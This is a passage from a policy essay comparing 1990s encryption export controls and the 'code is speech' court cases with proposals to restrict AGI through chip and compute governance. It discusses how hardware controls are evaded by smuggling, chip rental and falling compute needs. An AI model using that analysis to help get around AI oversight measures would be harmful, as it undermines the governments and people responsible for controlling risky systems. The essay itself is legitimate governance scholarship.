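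Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer quoted in The New Atlantis, put the matter more bluntly: "If one country shuts us down, we go to another country." May had similarly imagined encryption companies moving to Zurich. But the resemblance is weak evidence that Anissimov got the idea from him, since anyone who has heard of tax havens could think of it.

### Early proposals to control the chips

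Yudkowsky routinely challenged people who wanted regulation to describe one rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. In May 2003 he said that none of them had yet succeeded. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, accepted the challenge three days later.

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, proposed that any machine that learns and can do more than a set number of operations per second should have to start with human happiness as its only goal. He guessed that the threshold should be about 10¹⁵, a million times the speed of the single chip in Yudkowsky's paper. The rule was crude, as Hibbard more or less admitted, but his ideas for enforcing it were better. "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't," he wrote. The government could make manufacturers build a check into every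 chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. A stricter version would allow such chips only in inspected computing centres. He took the mechanism from an industry plan, which he opposed, to put copyright protection into chips.

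Hibbard also expected the police to find illegal projects through informers, because building an AI would take many people, and people accept bribes and fall out with each other. He thought there was an "overwhelming probability" that machine intelligence would first appear in a huge computing facility rather than a garage, a guess that has held up well so far. He listed cases that would defeat his plan, including an AI that needed only 10¹¹ operations a second and Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles.

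Gwern Branwen later examined the factories in more detail in an essay. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that fewer than fourteen companies made most of the world's chips, and that the cost of a new factory had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. In response to the idea that technical progress is unstoppable, Branwen argued that Moore's Law had held for sixty years with government subsidies and without any serious attempt to slow it. He accepted that file sharing had shown its robustness by surviving a legal assault, but pointed out that chip-making had never faced one.

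Branwen's essay only partly answers Yudkowsky, because it is mainly about brain emulation, the simulation of a particular human brain on a computer. By the estimates he cites, this would take at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, whereas AGI might need far less computing power if somebody found efficient methods. He therefore thought that slower progress in hardware would make AGI more likely to arrive before brain emulation. Although he believed governments could control the chip factories, he did not assume that this would stop AGI.

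### Encryption as evidence against an AI ban

In 2012 the Singularity Institute's executive director answered a long critique from Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* lists "differential technological development" among the topics worth researching. The term means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which is close to what Yudkowsky had called selective support. In the comments, a reader asked whether people thought it was hopeless to hold back AGI and, if so, where anyone had argued this in detail.

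Another commenter recommended one such argument and added two historical examples: environmentalists failed to restrict carbon emissions, and the US government "eventually gave up its attempts to restrict cryptography". The commenter used the encryption example as evidence that a ban on AGI would fail, and supported it with a passage from Schneier's discussion of whether scientific journals should publish research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Schneier recounts that the NSA controlled cryptography research in the 1970s and early 1980s by denying funding and classifying results after the fact. It abandoned classification when an international research community developed, and the government gave up on controlling software in the 1990s, when the internet became mainstream.

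That passage is odd evidence that controls are futile. Schneier thought the early controls "worked for a while" and that the export rules had kept encryption out of Microsoft Windows for more than a decade. Even if his history is right, a delay that long doesn't show that restrictions are useless, especially to someone like Leitl, who only wanted more time.

One participant argued that narrow restrictions on AI seemed far-fetched because cryptography had proved impossible to control while the rest of information technology was advancing. Governments, in this participant's view, should therefore consider slowing whole sectors, or even economic growth in general. Someone else doubted that this would be any easier than restricting AGI, but agreed that slower progress in computing ought to delay AGI, because the more hardware you have, "the 'dumber' you can be" about the software. This reasoning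 repeated Yudkowsky's descending line from 2001, but used it as a reason to restrict hardware.

Writers on AI policy have since drawn on the precedent more formally. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a widely read report on AI and security, cites the difficulty of regulating cryptography and network security tools through export controls as an example of poor regulation to avoid. It names the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate such controls. The warning is about export controls specifically, and the report leaves open which lessons from other technologies apply to AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for the most advanced AI, goes further and calls the parallel with the crypto wars "close". It argues that experts who know how to build these systems will move to whichever countries offer them the best rewards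 and computing infrastructure, a reason that has little to do with copying software.

### How much the precedent explains

The encryption precedent probably explains only a small part of why early writers on AI risk thought a ban was hopeless. The commenter who cited it to make that argument in 2012 was writing eleven years after *Creating Friendly AI*, and the Singularity Institute had long since settled on promoting friendly AI instead of trying to stop the unfriendly kind. Yudkowsky knew the encryption controls well and thought them ridiculous, so he could easily have cited them against Joy. He cited nuclear weapons instead, presumably because he was arguing about whether the world's governments could agree, and no such agreement had been at stake when the United States abandoned its encryption rules.

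The crypto wars may have had more effect on what these writers were inclined to believe. People who had spent years on lists with May and Finney were used to seeing governments as clumsy and surveillance as the worst outcome, which may have made a 1% chance of success sound about right to them. But their libertarianism would explain this equally well, and many of them were libertarians before they took any interest in encryption. Showing that encryption is a bad precedent for AGI therefore does not by itself answer Yudkowsky's 2001 argument. A critic would also have to show that governments can keep enough computing power away from the people who would break a ban.

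## The case that code is speech, and whether it covers AI models

While the cypherpunks argued that no government could stop encryption software, other opponents of the export rules argued in court that the US government had no right to try. Their argument, usually summarized as "code is speech", was that a program is a text and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people who publish texts.

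The claim that code is speech and the claim that controlling software is futile don't depend on each other. A government may be legally free to ban a program but fail to stop copies from circulating, or courts may strike down a ban it could have enforced. The speech claim applies only in the United States, but if it covers AI models, it could block an American ban, even one that would have worked.

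### Bernstein's cipher

Daniel Bernstein, the Berkeley graduate student who sued over his code, had written a cipher called Snuffle. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-length output that nobody can reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, because it is easy to build a cipher from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to show how. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

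In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. After a year of confusing letters he asked again, listing five items separately: his academic paper, the encryption program, the decryption program and two sets of instructions in English. In October 1993 the department told him that all five were munitions. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department decided that the paper was not a munition after all.

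In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, the government's lawyers argued that source code was conduct rather than speech because its purpose was to make a computer do something. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in April 1996. She saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French, and she noted that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are also functional but still count as speech. She also cited the player piano, which plays music from holes punched in a paper roll. The law protects that music even though the roll directs the instrument rather than a musician.

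Patel's ruling was the first in which a court treated source code as speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She had not yet decided whether the export rules were lawful.

### Why the licence was the problem

Bernstein won that argument in December 1996 because the rules were a prior restraint, meaning they stopped people from publishing until an official gave permission. American courts dislike prior restraints much more than punishment after the fact, because a prior restraint silences people immediately and may never come before a judge, while a newspaper that loses a libel case has at least published and been heard in court. Even national security often does not justify a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a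 classified history of the Vietnam War.

A licensing scheme for speech can still be lawful if it has the right safeguards. The Supreme Court listed three in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

- The official has to decide within a short, fixed time.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt hearing in court.
- The censor has to go to court to defend a refusal, and has to prove the case there.

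Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, found that the State Department's licensing scheme had none of the required safeguards. It set no deadline for decisions and allowed no court to review a refusal, so officials never had to justify one. She added that it made no difference whether the government cared about the content of the code, because an official with unlimited discretion can punish people for what they say or leave their applications undecided.

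President Clinton had moved regulation of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department three weeks earlier, so Bernstein had to amend his complaint to challenge the new rules. In August, Patel (1997) struck those down too in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, partly because they treated encryption differently from all other software. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she put the order on hold while the government appealed.

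A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers write source code for one another much as mathematicians write equations, because ordinary English is too imprecise for the details of an algorithm. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an export licence application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and the courts still had no say in the decision.

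The government also argued that it was only regulating what the code did. Fletcher replied that on this view any "direct functionality" would cancel all protection. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this shouldn't entitle the government to license speech. Her example is more relevant now that many people instruct computers in plain English.

Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. The panel found only that this licensing scheme applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and thought that much of it surely isn't.

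Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He wrote that hardly anybody can read source code and that the overwhelming majority of people who want encryption code want it to keep their messages secret, so exporting it normally meant exporting a tool. He accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work, but not one that would invalidate the rules for everybody. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher her majority, saw some merit in Nelson's argument and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

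On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, announced that a larger panel would rehear the appeal and withdrew the opinion, which had stood for less than five months. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel.

Bernstein continued the case because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer assured the court that nobody wanted researchers to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003. She did not decide whether the rules were constitutional, because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, promised to return to court if the government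 started harassing researchers.

### Protected code and lawful restrictions

Three weeks before Judge Patel first ruled that source code was speech, another federal judge had shown that such a ruling might matter little, in a case brought by Philip Karn. Karn had asked the State Department about exporting Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, and it cleared the book. He then asked about a diskette containing the book's encryption code, and the department ruled that the diskette was a munition.

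In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) assumed for the sake of argument that the code on the diskette was speech, but still ruled against Karn. He considered the export rules "content-neutral" because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications and did not object to any idea in the code. Content-neutral rules face a much milder test, which the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Such a rule must be within the government's power, serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than necessary. Richey thought the export rules passed easily.

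Karn also argued that the restriction was pointless, since anyone abroad could get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey would not consider this. The President had judged that the spread of encryption products would harm the country, and a court had no business second-guessing him. (After the move to the Commerce Department, an appeal court sent Karn's case back for a second round in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.)

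Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, had more success on the speech question. He taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post some encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to its rules, though a printed chapter of his textbook was not.

The trial judge ruled against Junger because he thought the code's function outweighed whatever it expressed. The Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and concluded that the First Amendment protected it. But he also wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, and that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the two.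 He left that weighing to the lower court, which would apply the amended rules.

Under Martin's opinion, the futility claim might be useful in court. He quoted a Supreme Court requirement that the government show a restriction on speech will relieve real harms "in a direct and material way". A government trying to suppress a program already on thousands of disks abroad may find this hard to show, although Richey's court gave the same evidence no weight.

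The clearest case of a restriction on code surviving a First Amendment challenge is *Universal v Corley*. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that defeats the copy protection on DVDs, and the film studios sued him. In November 2001, the Second Circuit upheld an order forbidding him to post the program or knowingly link to sites that carried it. FindLaw's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) summarises the holding that code can merit First Amendment protection, but a content-neutral rule may still prohibit posting code that gives unauthorised access to copyrighted works. DeCSS remained easy to find on other people's websites, so the ban did little to stop it from spreading. The case therefore supports the claim that controlling software is futile, even though Corley's free speech defence failed.

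### The slogan and the rulings

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the slogan "code is speech" has led many people to misread Bernstein's case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, calls the case a landmark that established code as speech. Rozenshtein thinks it established only that a text can be speech even though it is code. That leaves open whether a particular piece of code is speech, and whether the government is restricting what it expresses or what it does.

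The record supports Rozenshtein on this, although he is wrong that the government settled with Bernstein. Fletcher's opinion was the only appeal ruling in these cases to strike down a restriction on code, and her court withdrew it. The Sixth Circuit left the fate of the restriction open, and the Second Circuit upheld one in Corley's case. Other judges still cite Fletcher's reasoning, but her opinion has no legal force. People who say "code is speech" are right if they mean that source code can be speech, but those who mean that the government may not restrict code are relying on a withdrawn opinion and ignoring Corley's case, which still has legal force.

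### Are model weights speech?

These rulings concerned source code, not model weights. In early 2024 the Commerce Department was collecting public comments on open-weight models and was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led a comment signed by many civil liberties groups and academics. The signatories cited the source code cases and warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

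The best support for this view in those cases comes from Patel's first ruling. She did not accept function as a reason to deny protection, and even object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly, seemed to her to work as a language. The comparison with a player piano fits weights better than it fitted Snuffle. A piano roll is protected even though it means nothing until a machine plays it. A file of weights is also unreadable, and a machine uses it to produce sentences. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and build on them, much as cryptographers shared code in Fletcher's account.

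The analogy is imperfect. A piano roll is protected because somebody composed the music on it. Patel protected object code for a similar reason, since it translated the source program and so still contained what the programmer had written. Weights come out of training, so they don't translate any text that a person wrote. Patel was also less sure about machine languages than this passage suggests. In a footnote to the same ruling, she left open whether low-level languages, those closest to the machine, are speech.

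Rozenshtein argues that weights clearly don't qualify as speech in the way source code does, because people use source code to explain ideas to each other but use weights to make a computer run a model. He prints the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret the numbers, and a real model has billions of them. Experts can learn something from weights only by running the model or analysing it with other software.

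One could object that this is still learning, so weights do convey information. Rozenshtein replies with an argument that the legal scholar Orin Kerr had made years earlier against the Junger ruling. Kerr argued that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone and let them take it apart, but if that makes the padlock speech, then everything is speech, because every object conveys information about itself. This is a good argument, and it also weakens the case that source code is speech. But source code differs from weights in that a programmer can read it without running it, and it often includes comments meant only for people.

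Scientific data is a harder case for Rozenshtein. The raw output of a DNA sequencer is as unreadable as model weights, and a government that stopped biologists from publishing it would surely have to justify itself under the First Amendment. Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training data, but he answers that people mainly use them to run models and not as a description of anything. That is true of nearly everyone who downloads an open-weight model, but not of the researchers who study how models work. A court could follow Nelson's dissent and protect those researchers without protecting everyone else. On balance, Rozenshtein's argument is more persuasive, though it is a scholar's prediction and doesn't bind any court.

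### Papers, code, weights and hosted models

How well the First Amendment protects AI research depends largely on what someone shares. A paper about how to train a model has the strongest protection. Patel called Bernstein's paper "speech of the most protected kind", and the government did not dispute it. Human-readable training code has the next strongest protection under the Sixth and Second Circuit rulings, although a content-neutral restriction might survive a court challenge. Model weights may not be protected in their own right.

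Users of a hosted model receive none of these things, only its answers, so the company's right to publish its model is barely relevant. The users' own right to use it might matter instead. Rozenshtein compares this to a video game, which the government can't ban merely because its object code isn't speech. He thinks a restriction on weights could be unlawful if it kept people from using models at all, but most people use hosted models and never need the weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let a chatbot company invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not ready to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

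Rozenshtein also considers people who publish weights in protest, much as some cypherpunks wore their code on T-shirts. He thinks the First Amendment would apply to them, but the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest and restricted no more than it needed to.

If a court decided that weights are speech, the wording of the restriction would matter a great deal. A rule that let officials refuse permission to publish for any reason, at any time, without review by a judge, would have the same flaws that Patel and Fletcher objected to. Congress could avoid most of them by setting a clear threshold, a deadline and a right of appeal. The courts would then have to decide whether the danger justified the restriction, and the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon is at least as serious as the spread of DVD copying.

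A ban on AGI would also have to stop people from building it, and building it is further from speech than publishing it. Fletcher accepted that a city can require building permits, even though the city might misuse them to delay a newspaper's new printing plant, because building laws are not aimed at expression. A licence for very large training runs looks more like a building permit than the rules that stopped Bernstein from publishing four pages of code.

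## The case that AI can be controlled through computing hardware

Licensing very large training runs only works if officials can find the runs and stop unapproved ones. PGP ran on any home computer, so the US government had nothing comparable to look for and could only try to stop the program itself from spreading.

People who think governments can control AI concede most of what the cypherpunks said about software. They accept that algorithms leak and files are easy to copy. But training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, also takes a great many specialized chips, which come from a handful of factories and sit in large buildings with heavy power lines. A government can see, count and withhold this hardware. Bill Hibbard outlined this argument in 2003, when he remarked that chip factories, unlike chips, are not everywhere. The argument is much stronger now because training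 runs have grown so much.

### The size of a frontier training run

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures showing that OpenAI used 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026, about fifty million times as many. A home computer of PGP's day, doing perhaps ten million operations a second, would have needed about three trillion years to train GPT-6 Astra. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than twenty such runs every month.

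Training a leading AI model takes far more money than writing PGP, during which Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) reports that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That figure includes only the share of the hardware's cost that the run used up, but a developer must first obtain the whole cluster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Parekh puts the computing bill in the company's draft securities filing at $750 billion.

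### Four properties of computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than the other things AI needs because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few suppliers can make the chips. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a major buyer of computing power.

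Outsiders can detect a large AI computer because of its size. In early 2024 the biggest drew as much power as tens of thousands of American homes and filled buildings as large as several football fields. Such a building costs up to several billion dollars, and its owner has to apply for permits and a power supply. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. By contrast, a computer running PGP drew no more power than one running a spreadsheet, and May had pointed out that encrypted files look much like compressed ones. Sastry and colleagues admit that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The owner would have to report that, which would somewhat reduce the customers' privacy.

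Computing power is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. And while a chip is running one company's calculation, nobody else can use it. Neither is true of published algorithms. Sastry and colleagues give the example of encryption, citing the US government's failure to restrict the RSA algorithm in the 1970s. Once Kelly Goen had posted PGP to Usenet, he could not control who used it, and one person's use did not limit anyone else's.

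Chips are also easy to count, and each has a known speed and memory, so a regulator can write a threshold in numbers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Outsiders can do some of the counting too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of the leading developers use. Officials could not count the copies of PGP, though the export rules for encryption did rely on a number, the length of the key. But a programmer can lengthen a key at almost no expense, whereas ten times the training compute costs roughly ten times as much.

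The supply of chips depends on very few companies. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. A few governments acting together could therefore cut off most of the supply. The encryption program PGP, by contrast, had a single author at first, but other programmers could have replaced him using the published literature. The nearest thing to a bottleneck in encryption was the mass-market software business, where Netscape and Microsoft did ship weakened products.

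Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to use these properties. Governments could keep an international register of chips or require cloud companies to report large training jobs. They could also have manufacturers limit how many chips can work together, or require several parties to approve a large run before it can start. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable, and some of the measures would need fundamental research first.

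### Encryption compared with three other technologies

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He asks whether each poses security or safety risks, has both civilian and military uses, is hard for newcomers to develop, and has physical assets that someone can control. Encryption is the only one without such assets. Of the other three, only nuclear technology is hard for newcomers to develop and likely to remain so.

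The nuclear record is fairly encouraging. President Kennedy thought there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, but only ten countries have ever had nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread through espionage and independent research, but non-proliferation efforts concentrated on things that inspectors can find, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

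Vermeer's comparison supports hardware controls only for as long as AI needs unusual hardware. Although encryption also ran on hardware, he counts it as having no controllable assets, because it consisted mainly of knowledge, algorithms and software, and ordinary computers could run it. He thinks something like nuclear inspection might suit AI that takes large resources and equipment that officials can monitor. He warns that if people can eventually make dangerous models on general-purpose computers, controlling the hardware may be impossible, and aggressive rules could set national security against economic interests, as the encryption rules did.

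### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules. Gomes describes a network that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. At around $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. If each did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, then in nine or ten months they could match the total computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Smuggling on that scale is a serious problem if the aim is to stop a government, though the buyers would first have to bring the chips together.

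Smuggling chips is still much harder than smuggling PGP. Hoffman's single FedEx box held everything a foreign programmer needed, and one successful delivery could supply the world. But someone who wants 100,000 chips has to get all 100,000 past customs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

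Chinese companies have stayed close behind with a tenth of the chips. Gomes takes DeepSeek's R1, a capable open-weight model from January 2025, as evidence that export controls are insufficient, but that evidence is weakened by the fact that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that the first version of the rules allowed. But another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and British and American government testers assessed its hacking skills, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The paper calls the gap "real but narrowing".

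Someone who cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and cloud companies rent out some of the rest. A ban on exporting chips doesn't stop a foreign customer from using them remotely. But a cloud company knows how many chips each customer is using and can cut the customer off, which nobody could do to a PGP user. There are also fairly few sites. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud sites with AI chips in only 30 countries, with nearly half of the sites in China and the United States.

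Both kinds of evasion will get easier as chips multiply. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a government that waits has far more chips to track. Sastry and colleagues also worry about training spread across many data centres, since no single site would stand out.

### Falling compute needs

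Governments could reduce chip smuggling and anonymous renting by hiring more inspectors, but inspectors can't prevent better algorithms from letting people reach the same performance with fewer chips. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a nuclear bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum amount of computing power for AI that would keep it out of reach of ordinary computers.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives two other estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving fourfold a year,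 or a halving of compute every six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold a year, or a halving every seven and a half months.

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that exists today will take about 1/181 of the compute in five years and 1/32,768 in ten. The table applies this to a run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

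| If compute needs halve every | Chips for a three-month run today | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 320,000 | 16,000 | 830 |
| 8 months | 320,000 | 1,750 | 10 |
| 5 months | 320,000 | 77 | 1, for two days |

Ten such chips would cost about $300,000 at today's prices and fit in a small office, which is close to the lone-hacker scenario that Yudkowsky imagined in 2001. The table also assumes that the chips stay the same. Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites, found that hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year. Someone who could still buy new chips would gain from both trends, and a run that costs $500 million today would cost under $500,000 in five years.

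The ten-chip figure is probably too optimistic for the hacker, because some improvements make a large difference only in large training runs. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms had larger effects as models used more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical innovation that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

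Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested small runs directly, combining public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The runs used up to 10¹⁹ operations, about half of what GPT-1 took. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, halving every 13 months. Five years at that pace would reduce it to 1/24 instead of 1/181.

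The newest evidence points to faster progress at the leading companies. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Two days later, the independent evaluator METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

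This doesn't mean that compute needs are now halving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and a plot of loss against time doesn't separate that effect from falling compute needs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the new pace to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of research at once. If so, the new pace won't last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports a concern that the bend in the curve is a measurement artifact, though he doubts it.

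The eight-month estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains made afterwards. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Mowshowitz thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year, which would come to 100,000-fold in five years. The eight-month estimate is therefore probably too slow for the leading companies in 2026 and too fast for somebody with ten chips.

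### How long the barrier lasts, and for whom

An export control on chips only has to keep a rival behind. Because the leaders' training runs keep growing, a country may stay behind for as long as it has few chips. A ban on AGI is harder, because it has to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's reach while the compute needed to reach it keeps shrinking. Hardware controls would therefore only delay AGI, and the length of the delay would depend on who was trying to get around them.

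Chip controls would probably delay China least, because it already has a tenth of the chips, makes some of its own and can smuggle more. Most other countries are in a much weaker position, because China and the United States control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Even so, a university or a medium-sized company could afford 1,750 chips in five years, if it could find a seller. Compute needs would have to halve about fifteen times before ten chips were enough for an individual to use. That would take ten years if they halved every eight months, about six at the fastest rate in the table and over seventeen at the slowest.

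AGI may need more compute than GPT-6 Astra did, in which case everyone would have to wait longer to build it. A ban would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could no longer use very large runs to test which ideas work at that scale. But the hardware barrier hinders only training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so anyone who obtains the weights can run it without the hardware needed to train it.

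Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold as less computing is needed, from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁴ and then further. Each reduction would cover more universities, hospitals and small companies that have nothing to do with AGI. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, but a ban that had to stop people with ten chips could not. Its enforcers, much like the officials who tried to control PGP, would be looking for one forbidden use among a great many ordinary computers.

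## Did the encryption controls fail?

Whether the export controls on encryption failed depends on what they were for. People who cite PGP as evidence against controlling AI usually assume that they did fail. A single copy of PGP abroad was enough to defeat the controls if the government wanted to stop every determined foreigner from getting strong encryption, but it hardly mattered if the aim was to keep strong encryption out of the products that most people used.

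Officials cared a great deal about which encryption most people used. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the government had pursued Zimmermann mainly because it was worried about PGP's growing number of users. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed "no plausible threat to national security", but 20 million copies might. The export rules did not cover how many people used a program, so officials who were worried about its popularity could only go after its export.

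The committee also found some logic in the rule that allowed the export of Schneier's book but not the disk with the same code. Someone who has to type in the code has one more chance to make a mistake, and the controls relied on many partial barriers rather than a single perfect one. But the committee admitted that the rules looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme.

### Determined foreigners

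By 1999, foreigners had many strong encryption products to choose from. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 hardware and software products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. (This is Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, not the Gene Hoffman who sent PGP abroad by FedEx.) At least 167 of the products used one of five ciphers stronger than the US government's 56-bit standard.

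The team spent three weeks updating a list that a security company, Trusted Information Systems, had started in 1993. They posted requests on mailing lists, including the cypherpunks list, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. The team was not neutral. Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP. But the team published the full list of products, so anyone who doubted the total could check it.

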